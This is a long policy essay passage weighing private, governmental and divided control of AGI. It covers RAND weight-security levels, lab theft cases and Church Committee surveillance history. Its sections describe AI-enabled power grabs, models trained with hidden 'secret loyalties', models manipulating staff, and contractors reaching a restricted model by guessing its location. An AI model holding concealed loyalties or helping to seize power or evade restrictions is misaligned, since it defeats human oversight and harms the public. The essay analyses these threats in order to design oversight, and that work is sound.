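Defenders of private labs disagree about what "ordinary law" should include. Thierer accepts taxes and regulations that apply generally, but he relies on Kahn's experience, which is an argument against a specialized AI regulator as well as against state ownership. Thierer also told a House subcommittee that European rules and excessive state and local mandates were squeezing American developers. Huddleston and DeHaven favor voluntary frameworks and want Congress to limit the agencies' existing powers over AI companies. Their colleague at the Cato Institute, Juan Londoño, praised the June order for staying voluntary but worried that its vague criteria would let an administration punish companies it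 disliked.

Krueger wants much stricter control of private labs, and in effect Amodei does too, since he suggests that the government should be able to block training runs. Regulated private labs can appeal even to people who lean toward public control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favors an international project, but raises the concern that it would bring worse decisions, more bureaucracy and more concentrated power than "well-regulated private development". Strict regulation could also lead to the centralized project it was meant to avoid. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines domestic rules with an American-led public-private partnership that could gradually absorb the private developers. That might reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one, and the proposal acknowledges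 that such a project would need oversight by Congress and the courts.

The strength of the case depends on whether regulation is light or strict. Under light regulation, the public relies on customers, rivals and lawsuits, which deal well with bad products but poorly with a race or a catastrophe. A regulator that can refuse a release addresses more of these risks, but this power gives officials the discretion that Thierer fears. The Marginal Revolution post suggests that some of this discretion may be unavoidable. Its author expects the federal government to "lunge and take over the whole thing" if it feels it has no say over AI, and would therefore give it some permanent, limited power to interfere.

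## The case for giving neither sole control

A limited government power to interfere with private labs already divides control of AI, and some writers think dividing control should be the main aim. They argue that sole control of AGI would be dangerous in anyone's hands, so it is a mistake to ask whether security agencies or lab leaders would be better stewards. A good steward can also die, lose an election or change for the worse.

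The research group Forethought examined a closely related question, whether the West should merge its AGI work into a single project, in a rough research note first released in December 2024. Its best guess was that merging would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. But it was very uncertain, and said no one should be very confident that merging would be good.

### How AI workers could replace human cooperation

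Nobody can run a country, an agency or a company alone. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally would need soldiers, police officers, lawyers and clerks, and any of them could refuse, stall or call a reporter. They act as a check even where no law gives them a veto. AI workers could remove that check. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model, and if the copies can write code, read intercepted messages and operate drones, whoever instructs them needs far fewer people to agree. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of the AI systems that companies use internally, notes that traditional coups need many conspirators, while a small group with highly advanced AI might not.

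Plotters with a large supply of AI labor would still need the copies to obey them, and everyone else would have to lack AI good enough to expose or resist them. The copies could obey openly, if the model simply follows its operator, or secretly. Forethought warns that someone with access to training could build "secret loyalties" into a model, so that it serves one person while appearing to serve everyone. A rival lab has the skill to find such a fault and a motive to publicize it. If there were only one project, few people outside it would know how to look.

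The same danger arises with a president, an agency head and a chief executive, though each would start with a different advantage. A president commands the armed forces and would need AI mainly to replace people who might disobey. An intelligence chief works in secret and could use AI to replace analysts who might otherwise go to an inspector general. A chief executive has no troops but controls how models are trained, and could build a hidden loyalty into a model before the army bought it.

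A company could also gain power over a government without plotting to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a government that comes to depend on a company's AI for critical strategic work, while the company acquires abilities once associated with states, such as advanced cyberweapons, without a state's democratic checks. Officials might then find it hard to refuse the company's requests.

According to Forethought, a single project would make a seizure of power easier. It would have more resources than any one lab has now. With no competitor forcing it to sell its best system, it could keep that system to itself and leave the rest of the world with much weaker AI. The project would also be closer to the White House, because the president can give one project more attention than each of several.

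This argument concerns what could happen and has no precedent to support it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration of power alone does not establish that catastrophe will follow. Anyone predicting catastrophe must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. Replacing human workers with AI is one such explanation, but it applies fully only when AI can do nearly all the work that matters. Until then, a plotter depends on technicians, guards and the people who keep the electricity on. Wider access to powerful AI is not automatically safe either, because someone still has to monitor what people do with it.

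A private market could also end in sole control if the leading lab used AI to speed up its own research and left the others behind. To prevent this, Forethought suggests outside oversight of how the leader trains and uses its AI, cheap access for customers to models close to its best, and a duty to sell rivals the weights of somewhat weaker models. These would be models trained with a tenth of the effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. All of these remedies need a government strong enough to overrule the lab, so the argument against sole control offers little support for leaving the labs alone.

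### Splitting development, security and use

The most direct way to divide control is to give each institution a different part of the job. Companies would develop the models, security agencies would help guard them, and another body would approve the most dangerous steps. Forethought sketches much of this arrangement in a proposal in which several private labs would keep operating, the government would provide or require strong security, and no one could train a significantly more capable AI without a central body's approval.

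The central body could then stop a lab. A lab could refuse to build something the government wanted, and officials would have to persuade another lab. Courts could overrule the central body if it abused its power. Outside auditors could warn all of them, but their reports could stop a training run only if they went to someone with the power to act. If auditors under the September accord reported to the approving body as well as to the company's board, an unfavorable audit could delay the next model.

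A veto over training can block the next model, but it doesn't stop someone from using an existing model to seize power. The approving body would therefore need a say over how labs and agencies use finished models internally, including unreleased ones. It would also have to monitor any agency that protects a lab's weights, because that agency may be well placed to copy them.

Forethought also suggests dividing the work between a public project and several companies. The project would do only safety testing and pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with the companies, which would adapt and sell them. The law could forbid the project to lobby, advertise or invest in the media. The project could withhold an unsafe model from the companies, and they could expose faults in the models they received.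 But they could not stop the project from training models, and it might never share its best one.

Forethought concedes that rules like these are less robust than competition. A lab with rivals must sell good products to survive, while a government can repeal a rule requiring its own project to share. Forethought had seen no plan that would clearly stop a central project from ignoring the checks on it once it had enormous power.

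### Civilian public ownership

A civilian public body would keep AI out of the hands of both intelligence agencies and shareholders. Schneier and Sanders propose that if OpenAI and Anthropic fail in the markets, they should become national laboratories, with local or regional utilities running their data centers separately. They note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI labs, and that Congress already manages a research budget of $200 billion.

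Congress could stop the new labs by withholding money. The utilities might also be able to refuse them computing power, although Schneier and Sanders propose local ownership for economic reasons rather than as a check. Schneier and Sanders would match salaries to the civil service and let dissatisfied researchers leave, so any surviving private lab could hire those who left. Because they reject AGI as a goal, they do not say who should control it if someone built it anyway.

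*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) proposes keeping the private firms and adding a public competitor. The government would own data centers, hire its own experts and develop its own models. It would also regulate the private AI industry as it once regulated railroads. The law used to stop railroads from owning coal companies, because a railroad would favor its own coal over a competitor's. A similar rule could stop a company that rents out computing power from also developing models. Another would require chipmakers, cloud companies and model developers to serve all customers on equal terms.

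Under this plan no company could use the government's dependence on it as leverage. Sitaraman and Pascal point to Elon Musk, who acknowledged withholding his Starlink satellite service to thwart a Ukrainian attack. But a government with its own capable model would have less reason to care if a company refused to help with mass surveillance, as Anthropic did. Depending on its wording, the equal-service rule might forbid such a refusal. The power to stop the government would then rest with Congress, the courts and whatever independent overseers the law created. Sitaraman and Pascal see the need for these checks. They acknowledge that the government spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, and they ask for strict privacy rules.

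Their plan is not wholly civilian either. If superintelligence appears, they want public developers and "national security professionals" to encounter it first, in a closed, classified facility. They argue that these people answer to the public and that the government is generally good at guarding dangerous materials. But the public would find it hardest to hold anyone accountable for work done in a classified facility. The government was also far from having the capacity for this when they wrote. A pilot program that gave researchers computing power relied on private firms to contribute it, and a Pentagon platform for building AI ran on a private cloud.

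### Brakes inside a government project

Even a single government project could divide authority internally. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether to centralize, but sets out in some detail who could halt such a project:

- Any technician who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could stop a training run through one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.
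- The technician might have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams within the hour. A credible threat would reach the board and a senior official a few hours later.
- The president could also order a halt, through the same colleague, because the data center would have no connection to the outside.
- The board would have the final word on whether training resumed.

Congress would create this board by law and fill it with civilian technical experts. Hastings-Woodhouse partly models it on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints that board's five members with the Senate's approval, and no more than three can belong to the same party. It can only make recommendations, whereas the AGI board could forbid a step. In 1945, four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the atomic bomb, but they were not full members and their advice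 was not binding. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to avoid repeating that arrangement.

Researchers would need approval from a supermajority of the board before they trained a large model, moved it to the later stages of training, used it inside the project or gave it access to more systems. Each time, they would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe. A special inspector general could audit their work. A separate office would track China's progress, so that the people building AGI could not exaggerate the threat to justify rushing.

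These are mostly checks on building AGI. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe, but strategic decisions would stay with the wider policy establishment. A president could therefore misuse a model that had passed every test, and the board would have little say. Hastings-Woodhouse treats concentration of power as largely outside the plan's scope, although the project would prepare for a power grab by insiders, possibly with an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Military intervention would not help if the president were part of the power grab.

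### What divided control would cost

Divided control is slower, partly by design. Researchers cannot yet write full safety cases for models much more advanced than today's, so a strict board would delay AGI until they could. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this delay, but someone who thinks a few months' lead could decide a war may not. A spy on the staff could also abuse the power to halt a run by pretending to worry about safety. Requiring senior approval for longer halts would limit the damage.

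Each added lab, auditor or overseer brings in more people who might leak secrets or whom a foreign service might recruit. Forethought's proposal to make the leading lab sell its model weights to rivals would put those valuable files in more places. More projects could also raise the risk of accidents. If some AGI projects are likely to produce a system nobody can control, more projects mean more chances of producing one.

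*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an American-led partnership with first call on the most advanced chips, and perhaps eventually all of them. Private developers would not be formally banned from frontier work. The expected benefits are better security, greater legitimacy and less temptation to cut corners. According to the paper, the partnership would concentrate power further, but a few companies already hold most of it.

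Divided control might also collapse in a crisis. After a major cyberattack or a Chinese breakthrough, a president could press the board to approve a risky step, and Congress could suspend the veto it had created. A single steward can panic too, and then nobody else has the authority to correct the mistake. The more ordinary danger is that those who share control come to want the same thing. Labs want government contracts, and presidents want powerful AI. If a president and a chief executive agree to misuse a model, neither has reason to use the veto the law gives them.

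### Where the three positions part

People who favor the agencies, the labs or divided control disagree mainly on these questions:

- Can the government protect several labs from a determined foreign state, or only one? If only one, the case for a single project becomes much stronger. Forethought thinks several are possible in principle but says its researchers are not security experts.
- Will people with secret powers stay within the law and tell their overseers the truth?
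- Who is more likely to recognize an unfamiliar danger and respond in proportion?
- How easily could a president turn the agencies to political ends, or a founder turn a lab to private ones?
- Would a single project use its lead to be careful? Aschenbrenner thinks it could. Forethought fears that China would speed up in response, and that politicians who had justified the project as a race would find it hard to pause.
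- Is it worse to lose control of AGI or to let a few people control it completely? Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Someone who puts it much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for a more careful builder.
- Who has the right to decide for everyone else, and how much should it matter whom the public actually trusts?
- Is a single project coming anyway? If it is, the useful work lies in designing it well. Forethought doubts it, because rising costs could reduce the number of labs without reducing it to one. It also thinks the gap between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them, and that a good version of either would need a competent government.

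## Who can keep AI models and research secrets from being stolen

Aschenbrenner's case for a government project rests largely on his claim that a company cannot protect its models from a determined state. That claim is usually tested against *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff members of frontier labs and six government information-security specialists. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, such as cracking passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with guns.

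### RAND's five levels

RAND grades security by the kind of attacker it should usually stop. Each level includes all the measures of the level below.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security tests |
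| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access to the weights, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which run only a handful | Weights on a fully disconnected network except when in use, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

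In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. A state that badly wants a particular model can exploit flaws that the software's makers don't know about, blackmail an employee, plant a spy among the job applicants, or tamper with equipment before it reaches the data center. It can reuse the tools it develops, so each further attack takes little extra effort. RAND's researchers believed that no off-the-shelf product could protect an internet-connected system against such an opponent. Companies also know little about the attacks they face. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

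The experts disagreed most about the highest security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, national security agencies could not protect AGI either.

Research secrets are harder to protect than model weights. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so a lab can keep the few copies in known places and watch for large transfers. The methods behind the model are scattered through code, documents, experiments and people's memories, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can reveal some of them in a brief conversation or by letting a visitor see a screen. A thief with only the methods would still need chips and data to train a model, but China has capable labs that may gain more from a good idea than from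 last year's weights.

### Where the labs stand

Anthropic has published more about its security than most labs. The protections it described in 2025 were aimed at non-state attackers. They include requiring two people to authorize sensitive actions and limiting how fast data can leave the network. In its safety roadmap, updated on October 19, 2026, Anthropic says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" but cannot promise any particular level of effectiveness against future ones.

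The dates in the roadmap are more worrying. Anthropic aims to complete a major hardening of its systems by July 1, 2027, but it thinks its AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but on this schedule the model most worth stealing could arrive months before the hardening is finished. In May it doubted that isolated networks, the core of SL5, were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some systems in isolation soon, though it had not focused on the physical security to match.

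Other labs have disclosed less. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Google DeepMind claimed only SL2, and judges that claim credible but the level inadequate. xAI claimed, without giving evidence, to be secure against any motivated thief not working for a state. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, with a few SL4 measures at Anthropic and perhaps OpenAI. These accounts rely on the labs' own descriptions and outsiders' estimates, but none of them describes a lab as ready for a determined attempt by China, so Aschenbrenner is right that the labs could not currently withstand one alone.

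### What thieves have taken from the labs

RAND counts one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The models were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta had been sharing LLaMA with approved researchers when someone posted the weights online. Neither leak required a foreign spy. No theft of weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has been publicly confirmed, and their known security failures have involved lost research secrets and unauthorized access.

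In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The New York Times, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the FBI, because its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but the FBI was better placed to determine whether the hacker had such ties.

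The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. The files described the chips, networking and software of the supercomputers Google uses to train its AI. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. During this period, Ding was dealing with one Chinese start-up and founding another. He had an intern use his badge at Google to make it look as if he was in the office when he was in China. According to the 2024 indictment, Google found the uploads only at the end of December 2023, about 19 months after they began.

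The courts have not upheld the common description of Ding as a Chinese spy. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, but in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand, and on September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. The case is therefore much better evidence of how easily an insider could steal from Google than of what Chinese intelligence can do.

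In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally revealed information about its Mythos model through a misconfigured publishing system, and then exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April, a worker at one of its contractors got into Mythos and let colleagues in. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, following a Bloomberg report, explains that the group guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's naming habits, which they had learned from a breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that handles data for AI developers. They reportedly asked Mythos only for simple things, such as websites, to avoid attention. *Closing the AI Security Gap* adds that they got in the day Anthropic launched its restricted release. Nobody is known to have copied the model's weights, but the group didn't need them to get around Anthropic's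 restrictions and use Mythos.

These were mostly ordinary failures that a company can fix with money and attention, but it may not have enough reason to do so. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that executives probably know China has likely penetrated OpenAI, but expect at most a light punishment for bad security and think they could lose the race if they slow down to improve it. He stressed that this was a guess and that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking. The incentive he describes is still real, since much of the damage from a stolen model would fall on people outside the company. A law that set a minimum security level would change that incentive without changing who runs the lab.

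### What the agencies have lost

The model for a government AGI project is usually the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The army isolated its main laboratory at Los Alamos, censored the mail and told most workers only what they needed for their own jobs. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, still gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, independently passed on parts of the same design. Stalin knew about the project while it was still being kept from Vice President Truman. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American one. Codebreakers did not identify Fuchs until that year, and he confessed in January 1950. The FBI questioned Hall, but the government never charged him, partly because a trial might have exposed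 the codebreaking. Congress had by then required the FBI to investigate people with access to atomic secrets, but the design had already been stolen.

In the breach discovered in 2015, outside hackers, whom American officials linked to China, stole personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management. It is a civilian agency, but its files included the background investigations for security clearances. The hackers took records on 21.5 million people, with details of their debts, relatives and drug use, and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. They had entered with a contractor's login in May 2014, while officials were watching another intruder, and nobody noticed them until April 2015. Afterwards the agency enforced stronger logins, its director resigned, and the government set up a new bureau for background checks, with the Pentagon responsible for its computers. By then, a foreign government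 probably had records of the weaknesses of many people whom the US government trusted with secrets.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. The files seemed to date from 2013, so the thieves may have had them for three years. Nobody has publicly established how the tools were stolen. Microsoft fixed the most dangerous flaw a month before the group released the tool that exploited it, but many organizations had not installed the fix. North Korean hackers then used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. Russian hackers used it in NotPetya, whose estimated cost exceeded $10 billion. Before the tools were published, the NSA had promised tighter controls in response to the 2013 leak by Snowden, one of its contractors. But in 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general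 found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access.

The CIA's Vault 7 loss is the most instructive of these cases because the agency investigated it frankly. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing CIA hacking tools that a software engineer, Joshua Schulte, had stolen about a year earlier. The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks. Its internal review that October estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The unit that built the tools had shared administrator passwords, lacked effective controls on removable drives and let users reach old data indefinitely. The reviewers concluded that the unit had put building weapons ahead of protecting them. Lab insiders make the same complaint about their own executives. The reviewers admitted that if the thief had quietly given the data to a foreign state, the CIA might still not know.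 A court later sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes. Senator Ron Wyden, who released parts of the review in 2020, complained that the intelligence agencies still lagged on basic protections.

Jack Teixeira was a 21-year-old computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a top-secret clearance. From early 2022 he shared classified intelligence, including reports on the war in Ukraine, with friends on the chat service Discord. In September 2022 his superiors caught him taking notes on classified material and told him to stop, but did not revoke his access. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, after the documents had spread online. He was sentenced to 15 years in prison. The Air Force also disciplined 15 people over the leak.

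The agencies' losses were larger, but they also have far more secrets to protect and have faced the world's best spies for 80 years. They did keep some secrets, such as the F-117 stealth aircraft, which the Air Force flew for seven years before admitting in 1988 that it existed. The labs may also have lost more than anyone knows, because a competent foreign service would not publish what it stole. Both Google and the CIA were slow to notice thefts by employees with approved access. Google took 19 months to find Ding's uploads, and the CIA took about a year to learn of Schulte's theft. The CIA was not much faster even though it used clearances, polygraphs and the threat of a long prison sentence.

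### What the labs could borrow

The agencies still have advantages, and the strongest is counterintelligence. The FBI can get warrants and run informants. The CIA can recruit officers inside a foreign spy service, and the NSA can monitor hackers' networks for signs of their next target. No company can lawfully do most of this. The agencies could warn a lab about a planned attack or a suspect employee. The labs already pass some warnings to one another. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes a system for sharing threat information among the Forum's six members, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

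Security clearances would let investigators check an employee's debts, travel and foreign contacts far more thoroughly than a company can. But clearances normally go only to citizens, and Harris and Harris report that a large fraction of the researchers at American frontier labs are Chinese nationals. They want the labs to take the risk of Chinese pressure on these employees much more seriously. If the labs dismissed them all, the country would lose some of its best researchers, and some of them might then work for China. A government project would also have to choose between accepting the risk of Chinese pressure and losing these researchers.

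Classified networks offer the isolation that SL5 requires, but isolation is hard to combine with selling a product, because customers reach a model over the internet. RAND called for more research on special hardware that could let a model answer questions without exposing its weights. A government project that sold nothing could avoid this problem, and so could a private lab that kept its most dangerous model off the market. Isolation also does little against someone who works inside the network, as Schulte did. To protect against insiders, a lab or an agency has to make sure that nobody, however senior, can copy the weights alone. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Anthropic now recommends protection against insiders, including the chief executive. The same rule in a government project would have to cover the agency's director, and it would also make it harder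 to carry out the power grabs that Forethought fears.

The government has long extended such protections to private firms. Thousands of American companies handle classified material under government security rules. The government inspects these companies and clears their staff, but shareholders still own them and their boards still appoint their managers. Expertise can also move from government to AI labs, as it did when Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report that defined the top security level, proposes a national effort to reach it in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. A first draft of a detailed technical standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026.

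Accepting this help would still give the government some power over a lab, because officials who grant clearances can revoke them. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos, after he opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. A lab whose researchers all needed clearances would hesitate to do what Anthropic did and refuse a Pentagon contract. Congress could reduce this danger by letting people who lose their clearances appeal to someone outside the agency. The lab could also keep the encryption keys to its weights, so the people guarding the building could not open the files.

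Harris and Harris warn that American data centers rely on components made in China, some of which Chinese intelligence could use for spying or sabotage. A national project that used the same parts would have the same weakness, and moving production to the United States would take years.

### One target or five

Merging the labs would at least leave fewer places to guard. Suppose five labs each have a 10 percent chance of a major theft over some period. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. By this measure alone, a single project is safer if its risk over the same period is below 41 percent.

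The 10 percent figure is invented, and the labs' risks are probably not independent. Labs use much of the same software and some of the same contractors, as the Mercor breach showed. If every theft depended on one shared flaw, thieves would rob either all five labs or none. The chance of at least one theft would then be only 10 percent, but a theft would hit all five labs at once.

After a merger, spies who now divide their efforts among five companies could also all concentrate on one project. RAND notes that its ratings of each attack method describe a single operation, and that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. The merged project might therefore face a much higher risk of theft than any one lab did before, even with better security.

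The calculation also counts every theft as equally bad. A spy in the single project could steal the country's most advanced model, while a spy in the fifth-best lab would get a weaker one. An insider in the single project could also learn more, because researchers from all five labs would have pooled their knowledge. Strict need-to-know rules would limit the damage but slow the research, and such rules did not stop Fuchs.

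Most important, the example compares a government project with five labs that get no help. If the agencies could cut each lab's risk from 10 percent to 2 percent, the chance of at least one theft among the five would fall to just under 10 percent. A single project would then need a risk below that to be safer. A fivefold cut in risk at five separate sites is a lot to ask of the agencies, and experienced counterintelligence officers are scarce. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests giving the strictest protection first to the most dangerous models that labs use internally, such as versions with the safeguards removed, and extending it to the rest as better defenses become available.

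## What the Church Committee and Snowden showed about conduct and candor

An agency that guarded AGI would be well placed to use it, so the public would depend on the agency to restrain itself as well as to keep AGI secure. The fullest evidence about restraint comes from the Church Committee, a Senate committee that investigated the CIA, the NSA, the FBI and several other agencies in 1975 and 1976. Senator Frank Church, a Democrat, led the inquiry, which followed a New York Times report by Seymour Hersh that the CIA had been spying on Americans at home. The committee had subpoena power and obtained internal memos whose writers had never expected outsiders to read them.

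### What the agencies did before 1975

COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", was the FBI's secret effort to disrupt political groups and "neutralize" their members. It began in 1956 with the Communist Party, which had ties to Moscow. The FBI later added the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups, black nationalists, and the student radicals of the New Left. According to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), agents mailed anonymous letters to break up marriages and tried to get people fired. They falsely labeled members of violent groups as informants, which exposed them to attack. In Chicago they warned the leader of a street gang that the Black Panthers were planning to kill him, hoping he would retaliate.

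The Church Committee found that the FBI turned to these methods partly out of frustration with Supreme Court rulings that made it harder to act openly against dissidents. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, ran the program on his own authority, though some attorneys general and members of Congress heard about parts of it. He ended it in 1971, after burglars took files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent them to newspapers.

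The FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King began in 1962 as a security investigation of his organization, because the FBI suspected that he was taking advice from two Communists, according to a congressional report in the National Archives' *JFK Assassination Records*. In August 1963 the FBI's Domestic Intelligence Division judged that Communist efforts to influence the civil rights movement had failed. Within days, after King's "I have a dream" speech, the same division called him the "most dangerous and effective Negro leader in the country", although the facts about Communist influence had not changed. Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved wiretaps on King that October, and the FBI also hid microphones in his hotel rooms. It later mailed King a recording from those rooms, with a note that he and his advisers understood as a threat to release it unless he killed himself. By 1968 FBI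 headquarters wanted to destroy his influence in case he one day gave up nonviolence.

The CIA began opening mail in 1953, starting with letters to and from the Soviet Union, in the hope of finding spies. Over 20 years it opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters, including one to Richard Nixon when he was a presidential candidate, and built an index of almost 1.5 million names. The FBI separately opened at least 130,000 more. CIA officials knew that opening mail was illegal and worried mainly about the "flap potential", meaning the scandal if anyone found out. In 1970 the heads of both agencies told President Nixon in a signed document that mail opening was illegal and falsely claimed that it had stopped. They asked him to let it resume. Nixon agreed, then changed his mind five days later, but the CIA went on opening letters anyway.

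The CIA started Operation CHAOS in 1967 after President Johnson asked whether foreign governments were behind the protests against the Vietnam War. The agency found little sign that they were, but Johnson and then Nixon kept asking, and it collected more names with each new search. By 1973 it had indexed some 300,000 people and opened files on about 7,200 Americans and more than 100 domestic groups, although the 1947 law that created the CIA barred it from internal security functions.

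The NSA had two such programs. Under SHAMROCK, three telegraph companies gave the government copies of international telegrams. The Army had arranged this in 1945, as wartime censorship was ending, and the NSA took it over after its creation in 1952. The original target was the coded traffic of foreign governments, but the companies also handed over millions of private telegrams. Two defense secretaries assured the companies in the 1940s that they would not be prosecuted, and the companies apparently did not ask again before the program ended in 1975.

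Under MINARET, NSA analysts searched such intercepts for names on lists sent by other agencies. The early lists dealt with travel to Cuba and threats to the president. From 1967 the Army and others added people active in protests, and eventually the lists included more than 1,000 Americans. The NSA sent out the results without marking where they came from. Attorney General Elliot Richardson stopped the program in 1973, soon after he learned about it. Documents declassified 40 years later showed that Frank Church himself had been on a list.

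Every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Nixon's, Democratic and Republican, allowed or encouraged some political use of intelligence. Roosevelt asked the FBI to file the names of citizens who sent telegrams opposing his defense policy, and Johnson had it check the staff of his 1964 opponent, Barry Goldwater. But the agencies also started improper programs themselves and hid them from the officials they were supposed to inform. The man who ran the FBI's intelligence division for ten years testified that he never heard anyone ask whether a plan was legal or moral. Tom Huston, who had coordinated the 1970 proposal to Nixon, described how the targets could widen from a young person with a bomb to one with a picket sign, and then to one with a bumper sticker for the rival candidate.

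The surveillance had some value. FBI informants discovered a plan to ambush police officers and another to dynamite two city blocks, and the committee wanted the country to keep a domestic intelligence service but control it better. The broadest programs achieved much less. Between 1960 and 1974 the FBI handled more than 500,000 investigations of suspected subversives, but nobody had been prosecuted since 1957 under the laws that were supposed to justify those investigations.

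### The reforms of the 1970s

The Church Committee did not believe that exposing abuses would be enough to prevent more of them. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Attorney General Edward Levi issued rules requiring the FBI to have specific facts pointing to violence and crime before it opened a full domestic security investigation.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 then created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC). To wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence, the government would normally have to persuade a FISC judge that the target was probably a foreign power or its agent. An American's speech or political activity could not be the only evidence. Under these rules, the FBI could no longer wiretap an American on the attorney general's signature alone, as it had done to King.

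The reforms had two weaknesses that became important later. First, the 1978 law covered eavesdropping but not telephone companies' business records, and in 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that people have no constitutional right to privacy in the numbers they dial. Second, a president could ignore the surveillance court that the 1978 law had created. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to wiretap some international calls without a warrant and to collect phone and internet records in bulk. The New York Times revealed the wiretapping in December 2005.

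### The phone records

By then the government had begun moving these programs under the FISC's authority, and the court first approved the bulk collection of phone records in May 2006. The legal basis was Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Government lawyers argued that nobody could know in advance which calls would lead to a terrorist, so every American's records were relevant. The FISC accepted this argument and renewed its approval about every 90 days.

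At the time, phone companies sent the NSA daily records of who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. An analyst with reasonable grounds to link a number to terrorism could look up every number it had been in contact with, then those numbers' contacts, and then the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single search could reach about a million numbers.

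Americans learned of the program on June 5, 2013, when The Guardian published the first of Snowden's documents, an order requiring part of Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. The government soon confirmed that the program covered most Americans' calls. It also confirmed a separate program that collects the content of foreigners' communications under Section 702.

The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency's surveillance had helped disrupt more than 50 terrorist plots, but he conceded in October that the phone records had been important in only one or two cases. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent, bipartisan agency inside the executive branch whose members had access to classified documents, reviewed the phone records program in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014). The board could not find "a single instance"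 in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation of a threat to the United States, according to the ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*. It also concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorize the program.

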